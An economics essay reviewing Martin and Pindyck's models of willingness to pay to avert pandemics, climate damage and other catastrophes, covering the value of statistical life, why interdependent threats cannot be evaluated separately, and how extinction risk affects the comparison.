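| Share of population killed | Equivalent loss, η = 2 | Multiple | Equivalent loss, η = 4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.5 | 6.2% | 6.2 |
| 5% | 26% | 5.2 | 21% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 41% | 4.1 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 58% | 2.9 | 42% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 85% | 1.1 | 62% | 0.8 |

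The multiple shrinks as deaths rise. Each death lowers total utility by s units, however many other people die. But each further fall in general consumption lowers utility more than the last one of the same size, because people are already poorer, so a smaller fall matches each additional death. The multiple is close to s when very few people die. When about 5 percent of the population dies, it is near the flat fivefold multiple that Martin and Pindyck used in 2015, but that multiple would badly overstate the loss from a catastrophe that killed a fifth of the population. Even if everybody died, the formula would give a loss equivalent to only 88 percent of consumption at η = 2, which is one reason extinction needs separate treatment.

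Martin and Pindyck assume that a pandemic leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, though they admit that this was not true of Covid-19. Their utility function can also handle events that both kill people and reduce consumption, because the shares of consumption left after each kind of damage can be multiplied together. Suppose a climate disaster killed 1 percent of people and cut the survivors' consumption by 10 percent. At η = 2, the deaths alone would be equivalent to keeping 93.5 percent of consumption, and the cut would leave 90 percent of that, or about 84 percent of the original level. Leaving out the deaths would reduce the measured loss from 16 percent to 10 percent.

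### Pandemics and economic disasters together

The conversion describes a single event that has already happened. To find what a society would pay to eliminate a continuing threat, Martin and Pindyck build a model in which two types of catastrophe strike at random. Pandemics kill a varying share of the population, and economic disasters permanently cut everyone's consumption. Small events of both types are more common than large ones.

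They use the record of contractions compiled by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa for economic disasters. Their milder scenario is based on 36 countries since 1870. The harsher one is based on the United States, where contractions come out smaller but so much more frequent that the total expected loss is greater. In both scenarios, η is 3, s is 7, δ is 5 percent, consumption per head grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent. The WTP figures below come from putting these values into their formulas.

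| | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics: arrival rate λ | 0.02 (every 50 years) | 0.04 (every 25 years) |
| Average share killed | 4% | 4% |
| Chance within 20 years of a pandemic killing at least 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Economic disasters: arrival rate λ | 0.08 (every 13 years) | 0.29 (every 3.4 years) |
| Average fall in consumption | 12% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years of a fall of at least 25% | 18% | 3% |
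| WTP to remove pandemics if there were no economic disasters | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| WTP to remove pandemics, with economic disasters | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| WTP to remove economic disasters | 24% | 30% |
| WTP to remove both | 29% | 38% |

Martin and Pindyck summarise the pandemic result as 10 percent of consumption or more, every year, forever. The calculation needs three yearly rates:

- m is the average chance that a person dies in a pandemic. In the milder scenario it is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008.
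- r is the discount rate on society's total consumption, δ + g(η − 1) minus population growth, where g is the growth of consumption per head. Here it is 0.08.
- x measures how much economic disasters add to the weight of future losses, given people's risk aversion. Here it is 0.030.

The willingness to pay to remove pandemics is then

w = 1 − [(r + m − x) / (r + m(1 + s(η − 1)) − x)]^(1/(η−1)),

which is 1 − (0.0506/0.0618)^(1/2), or 9.5 percent. If x is zero, the answer is 6.3 percent. So background risk, in this case the threat of economic disasters, accounts for about a third of the total. Economic disasters make people poorer on average in the future, when a given percentage loss will cost them more utility, and a death counts in the model as a percentage loss. The effect grows with risk aversion. The milder scenario gives a WTP of about 10 percent at η = 2 and at η = 4, but background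 risk accounts for a fifth of it in the first case and half in the second. The threat of pandemics also raises the WTP to remove economic disasters, from 21 to 24 percent.

Two assumptions support the background-risk result. First, Martin and Pindyck treat every contraction as permanent. They cite evidence that countries regain about half the lost output on average, so the effect is probably smaller than they calculate. Second, they hold s fixed as people get poorer. If η = 2 and Hall and Jones's constant is set so that s = 7 at today's consumption, halving consumption would reduce the VSL from seven times consumption to three times. People would then give up a smaller share of their consumption to prevent deaths in a poorer future, and background risk would lower the WTP to remove pandemics.

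The 4 percent death rate is a bigger problem. Martin and Pindyck base it on the 1918 influenza in the United States, but that pandemic is usually estimated to have killed about 675,000 of some 103 million Americans, or 0.65 percent. They cite a study that they say put the American rate at 6.5 percent, which looks like a misreading of 6.5 per thousand. With an average death rate of 0.65 percent, willingness to pay falls to 1.8 percent of consumption in the milder scenario and 3.8 percent in the harsher one. They describe 4 percent as a conservative average, but it is a pessimistic one, even though a future virus could kill that share of a population.

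Even 1.8 percent of American consumption was about $240 billion in 2018, roughly 30 times the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency. Martin and Pindyck also cite several studies that found ways to reduce pandemic risk greatly for much less than the WTP. Their practical conclusion, that governments should spend far more on pandemics than they do, still holds after the correction.

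### Small risks and certain death

Economists estimate the exchange rate between deaths and income from small risks of death, typically around 1 in 10,000, so it may not apply to larger risks. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020) raises this problem for Covid-19, since social distancing in Bangladesh was expected to lower the average person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. A pandemic that killed 4 percent of the population would pose a risk 40 times as large as that reduction.

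In their 2019 draft, Martin and Pindyck expected people to pay much more than the VSL to escape certain death. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour had already found the opposite in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint* (2018), which used survey data on Americans' spending, investments and insurance to estimate how they trade money against health and survival. They calculated a VSL of $8.35 million but a "gunpoint value", the most a person would pay to avoid immediate and certain death, of only $447,000. The published article (2022) revised these figures to $4.98 million and $251,000, making the VSL about 20 times the gunpoint value.

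The gap exists because people can't pay more than they have. Ten thousand people might together give up $8.35 million to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death to each of them, but one person facing certain death could not pay that much to survive. The more a person pays, the more they value each dollar they have left, so their willingness to pay rises more slowly as the risk grows.

In the final version of their paper, Martin and Pindyck mention the gunpoint result and defend using the value of a statistical life (VSL). They argue that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying, and that they use the VSL only to set s and rely on the utility function for the rest of the calculation. Economists similarly measure risk aversion from modest gambles and then apply the estimate to disasters.

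The second reply is better, because the conversion formula already includes the flattening. The loss that the formula equates with the deaths of a share φ of the population is also what one person in the model would give up to escape a chance φ of dying. At η = 2 and s = 7, that is 0.07 percent of lifetime consumption for a 1-in-10,000 risk, 26 percent for a 5 percent risk, and 87.5 percent for certain death. On lifetime consumption of $1.6 million, the last figure is $1.4 million, an eighth of the VSL. The model flattens less than the estimates of Hugonnier and colleagues. They also consider the VSL the right tool when a policy slightly changes the risk to a large population, and would reserve the gunpoint value for cases such as terminal care. The gunpoint value is therefore a poor reason to give less weight to the deaths in an ordinary pandemic, but it does suggest that the conversion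 becomes less reliable as the share of people killed rises.

### How large the VSL is

Economists disagree about the VSL even for the small risks it is meant to describe. Workers who accept dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people, which would make estimates from wages too low. Journals may be more likely to publish high or statistically significant estimates, which would make the average too high. Martin and Pindyck cite studies of airbags and used-car prices that imply a VSL of $9 million to $11 million, and a study of soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist that implies only $3 million to $4 million.

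Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025), in *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life*, list a dozen earlier attempts to pool such studies, with results from $0.2 million to $14.4 million. The lowest results come from surveys in which researchers asked people what they would pay, and are corrected for publication bias. Newbold and colleagues pool 113 American estimates and suggest a central value of about $8 million and a reasonable range of $6 million to $10 million. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its recommended figure for its members from the equivalent of $4.6 million in its 2012 review to $7.1 million in its latest one. The chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* attributes the increase to better data and methods.

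A VSL of $8 million corresponds to s = 5, so Martin and Pindyck's value of 7 is fairly high. The next table shows how much the choice of s matters at η = 3, keeping their 4 percent death rate.

| s | Approximate VSL | Loss equivalent to 5% deaths | WTP to remove pandemics, milder | WTP to remove pandemics, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.2 million | 9% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 3 | $4.8 million | 12% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
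| 5 | $8 million | 18% | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| 7 | $11.2 million | 23% | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| 10 | $16 million | 29% | 12.8% | 23.0% |

Martin and Pindyck concede that the VSL overstates what a society would pay when very many lives are at stake, but they argue that even with a much lower s, WTP would be far above current spending. This is a good argument for spending more on pandemics, but it is less useful for ranking threats, because the order can depend on s. An economic threat with a WTP of 6 percent would rank above the milder pandemic threat at s = 3 and below it at s = 5.

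The age of the victims adds further uncertainty. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024) puts the loss from a Covid death at $4.47 million based on years of life lost, and at $10.63 million based on the average VSL for everyone. Using years of life lost would more than halve the measured harm of a disease that mostly kills the old. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* advises against adjusting for age, partly because doing so is controversial. Martin and Pindyck avoid the question by treating everyone as identical.

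### Poor victims and rich victims

They avoid differences in wealth in the same way, by assuming everyone has the same consumption before the catastrophe. This assumption is tolerable for a pandemic in one country, but much less so for a comparison with climate change, which is likely to kill mostly poor people.

The VSL rises with income because richer people can afford to pay more for safety. The OECD's recommended values are about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $8.5 million in the United States. The evidence for the lower figure is thin. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) found only 26 studies across the 172 countries that had been poor or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years. Analysts usually scale down a rich country's VSL using an income elasticity, the rate at which the VSL falls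 as income falls. An elasticity of 1, which the OECD recommends, means that a country with half the income has half the VSL.

The choice of elasticity greatly affects the VSL for the poorest countries. If average income is one fiftieth of the American level, a US VSL of $9.6 million shrinks to $192,000 with an elasticity of 1, and to $27,000 with an elasticity of 1.5, which the OECD suggests as a check for poorer countries. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* notes that people there may accept danger for little pay out of necessity, so a low VSL doesn't show that they care less about staying alive.

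Martin and Pindyck write that a wealthier person, such as Bill Gates, has more utility to lose by dying, but their formula implies the reverse when η is above 1. At η = 2 and s = 7, death lowers the utility of a person with a consumption of 1 from −1 to −8, a loss of 7. For someone ten times richer, utility falls from −0.1 to −0.8, a loss of only 0.7. The richer person would pay ten times as many dollars for the same reduction in risk, but each dollar is worth a hundredth as much to them. If the model were extended to unequal people, adding up utilities would therefore count a poor person's death as worse than a rich person's, while adding up dollars would count the rich person's death as worse.

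This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a climate disaster would kill 3 million people in low- and middle-income countries, and a pandemic would kill 1 million Americans. The last row of the table gives the losses in dollars as Americans value them, assuming that incomes differ by the same factor as the VSLs.

| Method | Climate disaster | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own VSL | $3 trillion | $8.5 trillion |
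| One global VSL of $2.7 million | $8.1 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Own VSL, weighted by the value of a dollar at η = 2 | $217 trillion | $8.5 trillion |

The OECD recommends that each country use its own value of a statistical life (VSL) by default, even for policies that affect several countries, and most studies of climate damage use country-specific values. The OECD accepts that a single value may suit some shared problems, including climate change. The value placed on a death also depends on whether it is calculated from the VSL or from the social cost of carbon, the standard estimate of the damage from a tonne of emissions. The Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, reports in *Two numbers, one decision* that the two methods can give values about ten times apart for the same climate deaths.

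The case for a lower VSL in poor countries is strongest when the people at risk would pay for their own protection. Robinson and colleagues point out that Americans pay close to $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 reduction in their risk of death, which could be a year's income in a poor country. A government that imposed the American value there would force people to buy safety with money they need for food. But rich countries produced much of the carbon dioxide warming the planet, and could pay for much of the prevention. When they do, a lower VSL makes poor people's deaths count for less without protecting them from overspending.

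## Why several catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Once deaths and lost income are in the same unit, a government can compare the willingness to pay (WTP) to remove each threat, w, with the cost of averting it, τ. Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove that the obvious rule, to avert every threat for which w exceeds τ, can fail when the threats are large. A society that follows it may avert too many catastrophes, and in some cases would have done better to avert none.

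### Two certain disasters

Martin and Pindyck add a second disaster to the two-date example in which consumption is 1 today and later falls by half. The second disaster strikes on the same later date and halves consumption again, so a society that does nothing is left with a quarter of today's consumption. At η = 2, utility is −1/C, so welfare is −1 today and −4 later, or −5 in total.

If society averts one disaster, its later consumption is a half and total welfare is −3, before counting the cost. Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates lowers welfare to −3/(1−w). When w is 40 percent, this equals −5, the same as averting neither disaster. Averting both gives −2/(1−w), which equals −5 when w is 60 percent. So society would pay up to 40 percent of its consumption to avert either disaster alone, but only up to 60 percent to avert both.

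Willingness to pay to avert a disaster is one third when it is the only threat, and rises to 40 percent when there is background risk from other disasters. The increase occurs because losses hurt more when consumption is already low. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by one unit, while a further fall to 0.25 lowers it by two.

Now suppose that averting each disaster requires a 35 percent tax on consumption at both dates, and that the tax for the second disaster applies to what remains after the tax for the first.

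| Disasters averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the simple test because its benefit of 40 exceeds its cost of 35, but society does best by carrying out exactly one. Once it has averted one disaster, averting the other is worth a third of remaining consumption, slightly less than it costs.

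Welfare would be much lower, at −6.67, if the two taxes added up to 70 percent of original consumption. Doing nothing gives −5. Martin and Pindyck multiply the costs instead, which they call the conservative choice because it makes averting several catastrophes cheaper.

### Disasters that strike at random

In the full model, consumption per head grows at a steady rate g, and each type of catastrophe strikes at random, independently of the others, with its own arrival rate λ. Each strike permanently removes a share of consumption, which can vary between strikes. Averting a type means setting its λ to zero in return for a constant tax τ.

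At η = 2, welfare depends on the average value of 1/C. Economic growth lowers that average by g a year. A disaster that halves consumption doubles 1/C, so if it comes once a century it pushes the average up by 1 percent a year. In general, let z be the share of consumption that remains after a strike. A threat then has the weight

x = λ(E[z^(1−η)] − 1),

where E means the average over strikes of different sizes. Let r be δ + g(η − 1), and let X be the sum of x over all threats. Expected welfare is

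−1 / [(η − 1)(r − X)].

Averting threat i removes xᵢ from X. Society is indifferent between paying w and living with the threat when

(1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) = (r − X + xᵢ) / (r − X).

Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a threat as B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1. From the equation above, the benefit for threat i is Bᵢ = xᵢ/(r − X). The denominator is the same for every threat, so the benefit of averting several threats is the sum of the benefits of averting each one, although the same is not true of WTP.

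Suppose a war and a crop disease would each permanently halve consumption, and each strikes once a century on average. With δ and g at 2 percent and η = 2, r is 0.04 and each x is 0.01. For averting either threat alone, B is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which gives a WTP of 33 percent. For averting both, B is 1 and the WTP is 50 percent. If only one threat existed, B would be 0.01/0.03 and the WTP 25 percent.

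(The sum is exact only because the disasters arrive at random. In the two-date example, where both are certain to strike at once, B is 0.67 for each disaster and 1.5 for the pair.)

### Benefits add, costs multiply

Martin and Pindyck measure cost in the same way, as K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. A permanent tax of τ multiplies welfare by 1 + K, which makes it worse because welfare is a negative number. Two taxes multiply it by (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂). If society averts a set S of catastrophes, its welfare is therefore its present welfare divided by

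V = (1 + sum of B over S) / (product of (1 + K) over S).

The best set is the one with the highest V. Doing nothing gives V = 1. At η = 2, a V of 1.2 is as good as a permanent 20 percent rise in consumption.

If averting the war and averting the crop disease each cost 30 percent of consumption, each K is 0.43. Averting one gives V = 1.5/1.43 = 1.05. Averting both gives V = 2/2.04 = 0.98, which is worse than doing nothing (V = 1), even though each project on its own is worth 33 percent of consumption and costs 30 percent.

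Now suppose society is definitely going to avert the war. It should avert the crop disease as well only if this raises V:

(1 + B₁ + B₂) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)] > (1 + B₁) / (1 + K₁).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

The right-hand side is the hurdle rate. A project considered alone needs a benefit-cost ratio above 1, but here the crop disease project needs a ratio above 1.5 and has only 1.17. The hurdle can be much higher. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with η = 3, the WTP to avert a large threat is 60 percent, while the WTP to avert a small one is 20 percent and the cost of averting it is 10 percent. The small project's ratio is 2.4, but the hurdle is 6.25. Once the large threat is gone, averting the small one is worth only about 4 percent of remaining consumption.

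The hurdle for the crop disease rises because a society free of war expects to be richer, and a richer society loses less utility when disease takes a given share of its consumption. Martin and Pindyck instead explain the hurdle by saying that paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so a second tax hurts more. But being poorer increases the harm from the disease and the harm from the second tax in the same proportion, so K₁, the cost of the first project, drops out of the inequality. The hurdle would still be 1.5 even if averting the war cost nothing.

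The WTP to avert the crop disease in isolation depends on what the analyst assumes about war. It is 33 percent if the war threat remains and 25 percent if the analyst ignores war. In this model, the true figure always lies between a lower limit, the WTP with no other threats, and an upper limit, the WTP with every other threat present. Where it lies depends on which other threats society averts. A project that costs less than the lower limit therefore belongs in the best set. Society should never carry out a project that costs more than the upper limit, a result Martin and Pindyck call "do no harm". Only projects with costs between the two limits need the full calculation.

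Martin and Pindyck's formula implies that a climate study ignoring other threats will tend to recommend too little action. Their warning against averting every catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test applies to analysts who have already accounted for the risk of other catastrophes.

### The best project can be the wrong one

With more than two threats, the order in which they are chosen starts to matter. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large threat and two identical smaller ones, at η = 2. Averting the large threat is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Averting each smaller threat is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

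| Threats averted | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| One small | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Large and one small | 2.6 / 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Both small | 2.2 / 1.5625 | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.344 | 1.37 |

The best plan is to avert the two small threats and live with the large one, even though a government that could carry out only one project should avert the large threat. Averting both small threats brings more benefit than averting the large one (1.2 against 1) for only slightly more cost (a combined tax of 36 percent against 33). A government that started with the large threat, then added the next best project for as long as V kept rising, would end up averting the large threat and one small one. An analyst who judged each threat as if it were the only one would reject all three projects, because the WTPs would be 31 percent for the large threat and 19 percent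 for each small one, just below their costs.

The result depends on how large the costs and benefits are. Martin and Pindyck note in the 2014 working paper that society should avert all three catastrophes if every benefit B and cost K were small enough. Dividing each B and K by ten is sufficient.

Ranking projects by B/K would have worked here, since the ratio is 2.4 for the small threats and 2 for the large one, but it does not always work. Martin and Pindyck give another example in which the first project has B = 8 and K = 0.4, a ratio of 20, and the second has B = 36 and K = 4, a ratio of 9. Society does best to carry out only the second project, despite its lower ratio. This gives a V of 7.4, compared with 6.4 for the first project alone or for both together. These numbers are extreme, however, since at η = 2 the second project would cost 80 percent of consumption.

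In general, an analyst has to compare every set of threats that society could avert. Seven threats have 128 sets and twenty have about a million, which a computer can easily check. Martin and Pindyck prove a few results that narrow the search. If any threat has a WTP above its cost, society should avert at least one threat, though perhaps not that one. If a threat belongs in the best set, so does any other threat with a higher WTP and a lower cost. A threat with the highest WTP and the lowest cost belongs in the best set if its WTP exceeds its cost.

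A change in one threat can also alter what society should do about another. Martin and Pindyck consider three threats that cost 20, 10 and 5 percent of consumption to avert, at η = 2. The 10 percent project is worth 50 percent of consumption and the 5 percent project is worth 20. If the most expensive project is worth less than 36 percent, society should carry out only the two cheaper ones. Between 36 and 73 percent it should carry out all three. Above 73 percent it should drop the cheapest, although nothing about that project has changed, and above 89 percent it should carry out only the most expensive. (These thresholds come from the formula. Martin and Pindyck give 30, 70 and 90 percent.)

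### How risk aversion changes the choice

The choice among one large and two small threats depends heavily on η. The next table keeps the WTPs and costs fixed and shows the permanent rise in consumption that would be as good as each plan.

| Threats averted | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 33% | 33% | 33% | **33%** |
| One small | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Large and one small | 71% | 50% | 39% | 26% |
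| Both small | 64% | 50% | **41%** | 30% |
| All three | **118%** | **61%** | 37% | 14% |

Society should avert all three threats at η = 1.5, the two small ones at η = 2, and only the large one at η = 3. Martin and Pindyck prove that when risk aversion is high enough, it is always best to avert exactly one catastrophe, the one with the highest value of (1 − τ)/(1 − w). The best set to avert can change erratically as risk aversion rises toward that level. They drew random costs and WTPs for eight catastrophes and nicknamed one "doomsday". At η = 5 society should avert only doomsday. At η = 4 it should avert two others instead, and at η = 3 it should avert three, still not including doomsday. Doomsday returns to the best set only at lower values of η.

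This result treats the WTPs as given, but w depends on η. In the example of the war and the crop disease, raising η from 2 to 3 increases r to 0.06 and each x to 0.03. Then r − X is zero and expected welfare is minus infinity, so society would give up almost anything to avert either threat. Once it has averted one, averting the other is worth 29 percent of consumption, compared with 25 percent at η = 2. In this example, greater risk aversion makes it easier to justify averting both. The proof covers only how to combine a given list of WTPs, so it is not a reason to think that more cautious societies should avert fewer catastrophes.

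At η = 1 the interdependence disappears. With logarithmic utility, losing half of consumption reduces utility by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so background risk does not affect WTP. The WTP to avert the war is 29 percent with or without the crop disease. Each catastrophe and each tax then subtracts a fixed amount from welfare, and society should carry out every project for which w exceeds τ. This result also depends on each tax taking a share of the consumption left after the others. If each takes a share of original consumption instead, every tax still increases the utility lost to the next.

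Much of the theory's practical importance therefore depends on risk aversion, η. If η is only just above 1, as in the study of reported happiness that Dietz and Hepburn cite, the simple rule is nearly right. If it is 3 or 4, the rule can be badly wrong. If it is below 1, other threats lower the WTP to avert each one instead of raising it.

### Many small threats

Small projects can cause the same trouble if there are enough of them. Suppose a society faces 200 independent threats, and averting each is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve all 200 projects, but the taxes to fund them would leave only 5 percent of consumption. The 2014 working paper uses a case like this to argue that some interdependence among projects is inevitable.

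By Martin and Pindyck's formula, the best number to avert is

1/log(1 + K) − 1/B,

which is 17 at η = 2, nine at η = 3 and six at η = 4. The benefit-cost ratio of each project is about 1.34 at η = 2, and after 17 projects the hurdle has risen to about the same level. The total number of threats doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly. The threats that society leaves alone are background risk, so 200 threats would give each project a higher WTP than 50 would.

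The problem had come up much earlier in ordinary public policy. In 1989 the economists John Hoehn and Alan Randall argued that too many proposals pass the cost-benefit test when analysts evaluate them separately, because the economy has limited capacity to pay for them.

Small threats can also crowd out a large one. Let b and k be the benefit and cost of averting each small threat. If there are plenty of them, society should avert the large threat only if

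B/log(1 + K) > b/log(1 + k).

Suppose that η = 4 and that averting a small threat is worth 1 percent of consumption and costs 0.5 percent. A large project that costs 5 percent must then be worth 8.7 percent, rather than just over 5. If the small projects cost only 0.25 percent each, the large one must be worth 15 percent. These thresholds apply only if there are enough small threats worth averting, about 34 in the first case and 100 in the second. With fewer, the large project wouldn't need to be worth as much.

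### Partial reductions, shared policies and windfalls

Governments can rarely eliminate a threat, but they can often make it less likely. Martin and Pindyck model this by splitting a threat into two types of catastrophe, one that society can avert and one that it cannot. If a policy would stop 30 percent of pandemics, those are the first type and the other 70 percent are the second. Reducing a risk by a share p then has a benefit of exactly pB, where B is the benefit of eliminating it. WTP falls less than proportionally. For example, if eliminating a risk is worth 50 percent of consumption at η = 2, halving it is worth 33 percent.

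When a government can choose how far to reduce each risk, the best policy depends on how costs rise as it reduces the risk further. Martin and Pindyck first suppose that the earliest precautions cost almost nothing and the last ones are prohibitively expensive. The government should then do something about every threat, but because of the hurdle, it should do less about each one than it would if it compared only that threat's own B and K.

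If each further step in reducing a threat costs the same share of remaining consumption, the choice is nearly all or nothing, with at most one threat reduced partway. This assumption might hold for a virus that can come from either goats or chimpanzees, if research on each animal removes part of the risk at a similar price. For the pair of projects with ratios of 20 and 9, society should now carry out the first in full and reduce the second risk by 37 percent, which raises V from 7.4 to 8.8.

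Rising costs seem more realistic, and Martin and Pindyck say that eliminating a threat completely may be impossible or prohibitively expensive. The claim that society should ignore some serious catastrophes altogether therefore holds mainly for policies that come as a single large package. For other policies, the theory is about how to divide effort among the threats.

A single policy may also reduce two risks. Better intelligence work could prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism, so the model adds the two benefits and counts the cost once. Suppose each threat has a WTP of 4 percent at η = 2 and the policy costs 6 percent. Neither threat alone would justify the policy, but the combined benefit B is 0.083 and the cost K is only 0.064. If the policy halved one risk and cut the other by a fifth, its benefit would be 0.5B₁ + 0.2B₂. This method can value the shared measures that Wiener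 wanted governments to look for. If a policy makes another catastrophe more likely, the sum could include a negative term for that harm.

The formulas also cover projects that may bring large gains, such as basic research. The benefits of these projects add and their costs multiply, as they do for averting catastrophes, so the two kinds of project compete. Gains are worth less than avoiding losses of the same proportion. With η = 2 and no other threats, a project that would double consumption once a century on average is worth 11 percent of consumption, while averting a disaster that halves it once a century is worth 25 percent. With logarithmic utility, however, both would be worth 29 percent.

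### If prevention slows growth instead

A referee for the *American Economic Review* pointed out that the interdependence vanishes if costs and benefits both change the growth rate of consumption rather than its level. Suppose that averting threat i lowers growth by τᵢ a year. The denominator of expected welfare, r − X, then rises by xᵢ because the threat has gone and falls by (η − 1)τᵢ because growth is slower. Society should act whenever

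xᵢ > (η − 1)τᵢ,

whatever it does about other threats. At η = 2, averting a disaster that halves consumption once a century is worth up to one percentage point of growth, whether there are no other threats or ten.

Costs and benefits are symmetrical in this version, but not in the original model. There, averting a threat adds a fixed amount to r − X, which matters less as r − X grows, while each tax takes the same proportion of consumption regardless of how many taxes came before it.

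Martin and Pindyck accept the point about benefits but think it much less reasonable to treat costs as reductions in growth, so they follow convention and treat them as reductions in the level of consumption. This is right for most of their examples. Inspecting shipping containers, for instance, takes a fairly steady share of output every year, whereas a policy that took one percentage point off growth would reduce consumption by about 1 percent after a year and 39 percent after fifty years. But some of the measures Posner favoured, such as controls on biological research, could slow the growth of knowledge and so of income. For those measures, treating costs as reductions in growth may be more accurate, and the case for judging each threat separately is stronger.

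### Later extensions and a reversal

Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, extend the interdependence result to catastrophes that cause deaths.

*Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) raises a more direct objection, that governments don't decide once and for all whether to avert a catastrophe. They can spread their efforts over decades and adjust them slightly each year, so each decision may be marginal even when the total effort is not. In the paper's model, a society has a fixed income, and the arrival rate of each catastrophe depends on a stock of pollution that builds up unless society pays to control it. Tsur and Zemel set η = 2 and δ = 3 percent, and calculate how much society should spend on control in the long run.

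| Threats faced | Share of income spent on each mild threat | Share of income spent on each severe threat |
|---|---|---|
| One mild | 40% | – |
| Two mild | 40% | – |
| One severe | – | 50% |
| Two severe | – | 49% |
| One mild and one severe | 30% | 50% |

Spending 50 percent of income eliminates a threat completely. The threats remain interdependent, since a severe threat draws money away from a mild one. Adding a second identical threat raises the spending on each when damage is lower than in the table's mild case, but lowers it when damage is higher, because society is already spending so much that further sacrifices are very painful.

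The two models probably differ because Tsur and Zemel add costs together, as shares of a fixed income, while Martin and Pindyck multiply them. When costs multiply, spending on one threat does not make the tax for the next less worthwhile. In the examples with identical threats, a second threat reduces spending on each only when the two together take more than 80 percent of income, which is far from any real budget. At lower levels of spending, other threats strengthen the case for acting, as Martin and Pindyck describe.

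The effect of background risk reverses if the other threat is extinction. Protecting people's harvests is worth more if a war may make them poorer, but less if a catastrophe may leave no one alive to benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, shows that a constant yearly risk of extinction adds to the discount rate, and applies this to asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war.

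In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) build on the same idea by modelling people whose only reason for impatience is the risk of dying. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts the future for both their own mortality and human extinction. A family that replaces its dead with children discounts only for extinction, because having children cannot insure against it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

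That conclusion depends on how much of the risk the investment removes. Suppose δ is 2 percent and every year of human survival is equally valuable. Cutting the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 percent to zero is worth 2.4 years of present wellbeing, while cutting it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent is worth 1.1 years. A reduction of a given size is therefore worth less when the risk is high. But eliminating the 1 percent risk entirely is worth 16.7 years, so the case for paying to eliminate a risk is stronger when the risk is larger.

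Extinction risk has little effect on the value of averting other disasters unless it is large. With no extinction risk, willingness to pay (WTP) to avert a disaster that halves consumption once a century is 25 percent of consumption at η = 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more if only natural dangers count, and perhaps one or two orders of magnitude less with nuclear and biological weapons. Even an expected lifespan of 3,000 years would lower WTP only to 24.8 percent, while an extinction risk of 1 percent a year would lower it to 20 percent.

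## What the seven-catastrophe calculation shows

Martin and Pindyck applied their selection rule to seven threats, using figures they describe as "speculative and largely illustrative". They set both the time preference rate δ and economic growth at 2 percent, and calculated the willingness to pay (WTP) to avert each threat assuming that the other six remain.

| Catastrophe | Arrival rate λ | Average loss per strike | Cost τ | WTP, η = 2 | WTP, η = 4 |
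|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All seven | | | 16% | 33.9% | 44.2% |

WTP exceeds cost in every row, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve all seven projects.

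### Where the inputs came from

The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes are based on the most data. A 2013 study by Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues covered 2,597 disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008, or about one per country every three years. Half were floods, 40 percent storms and 10 percent earthquakes. The average loss of 1 percent is much less certain than the arrival rates, because only the worst 1 percent of disasters had a statistically significant effect on GDP ten years later, lowering it by 28 percent. If the others did no lasting damage, the average loss would be 0.28 percent, and none of the three projects would be worth its cost at η = 2.

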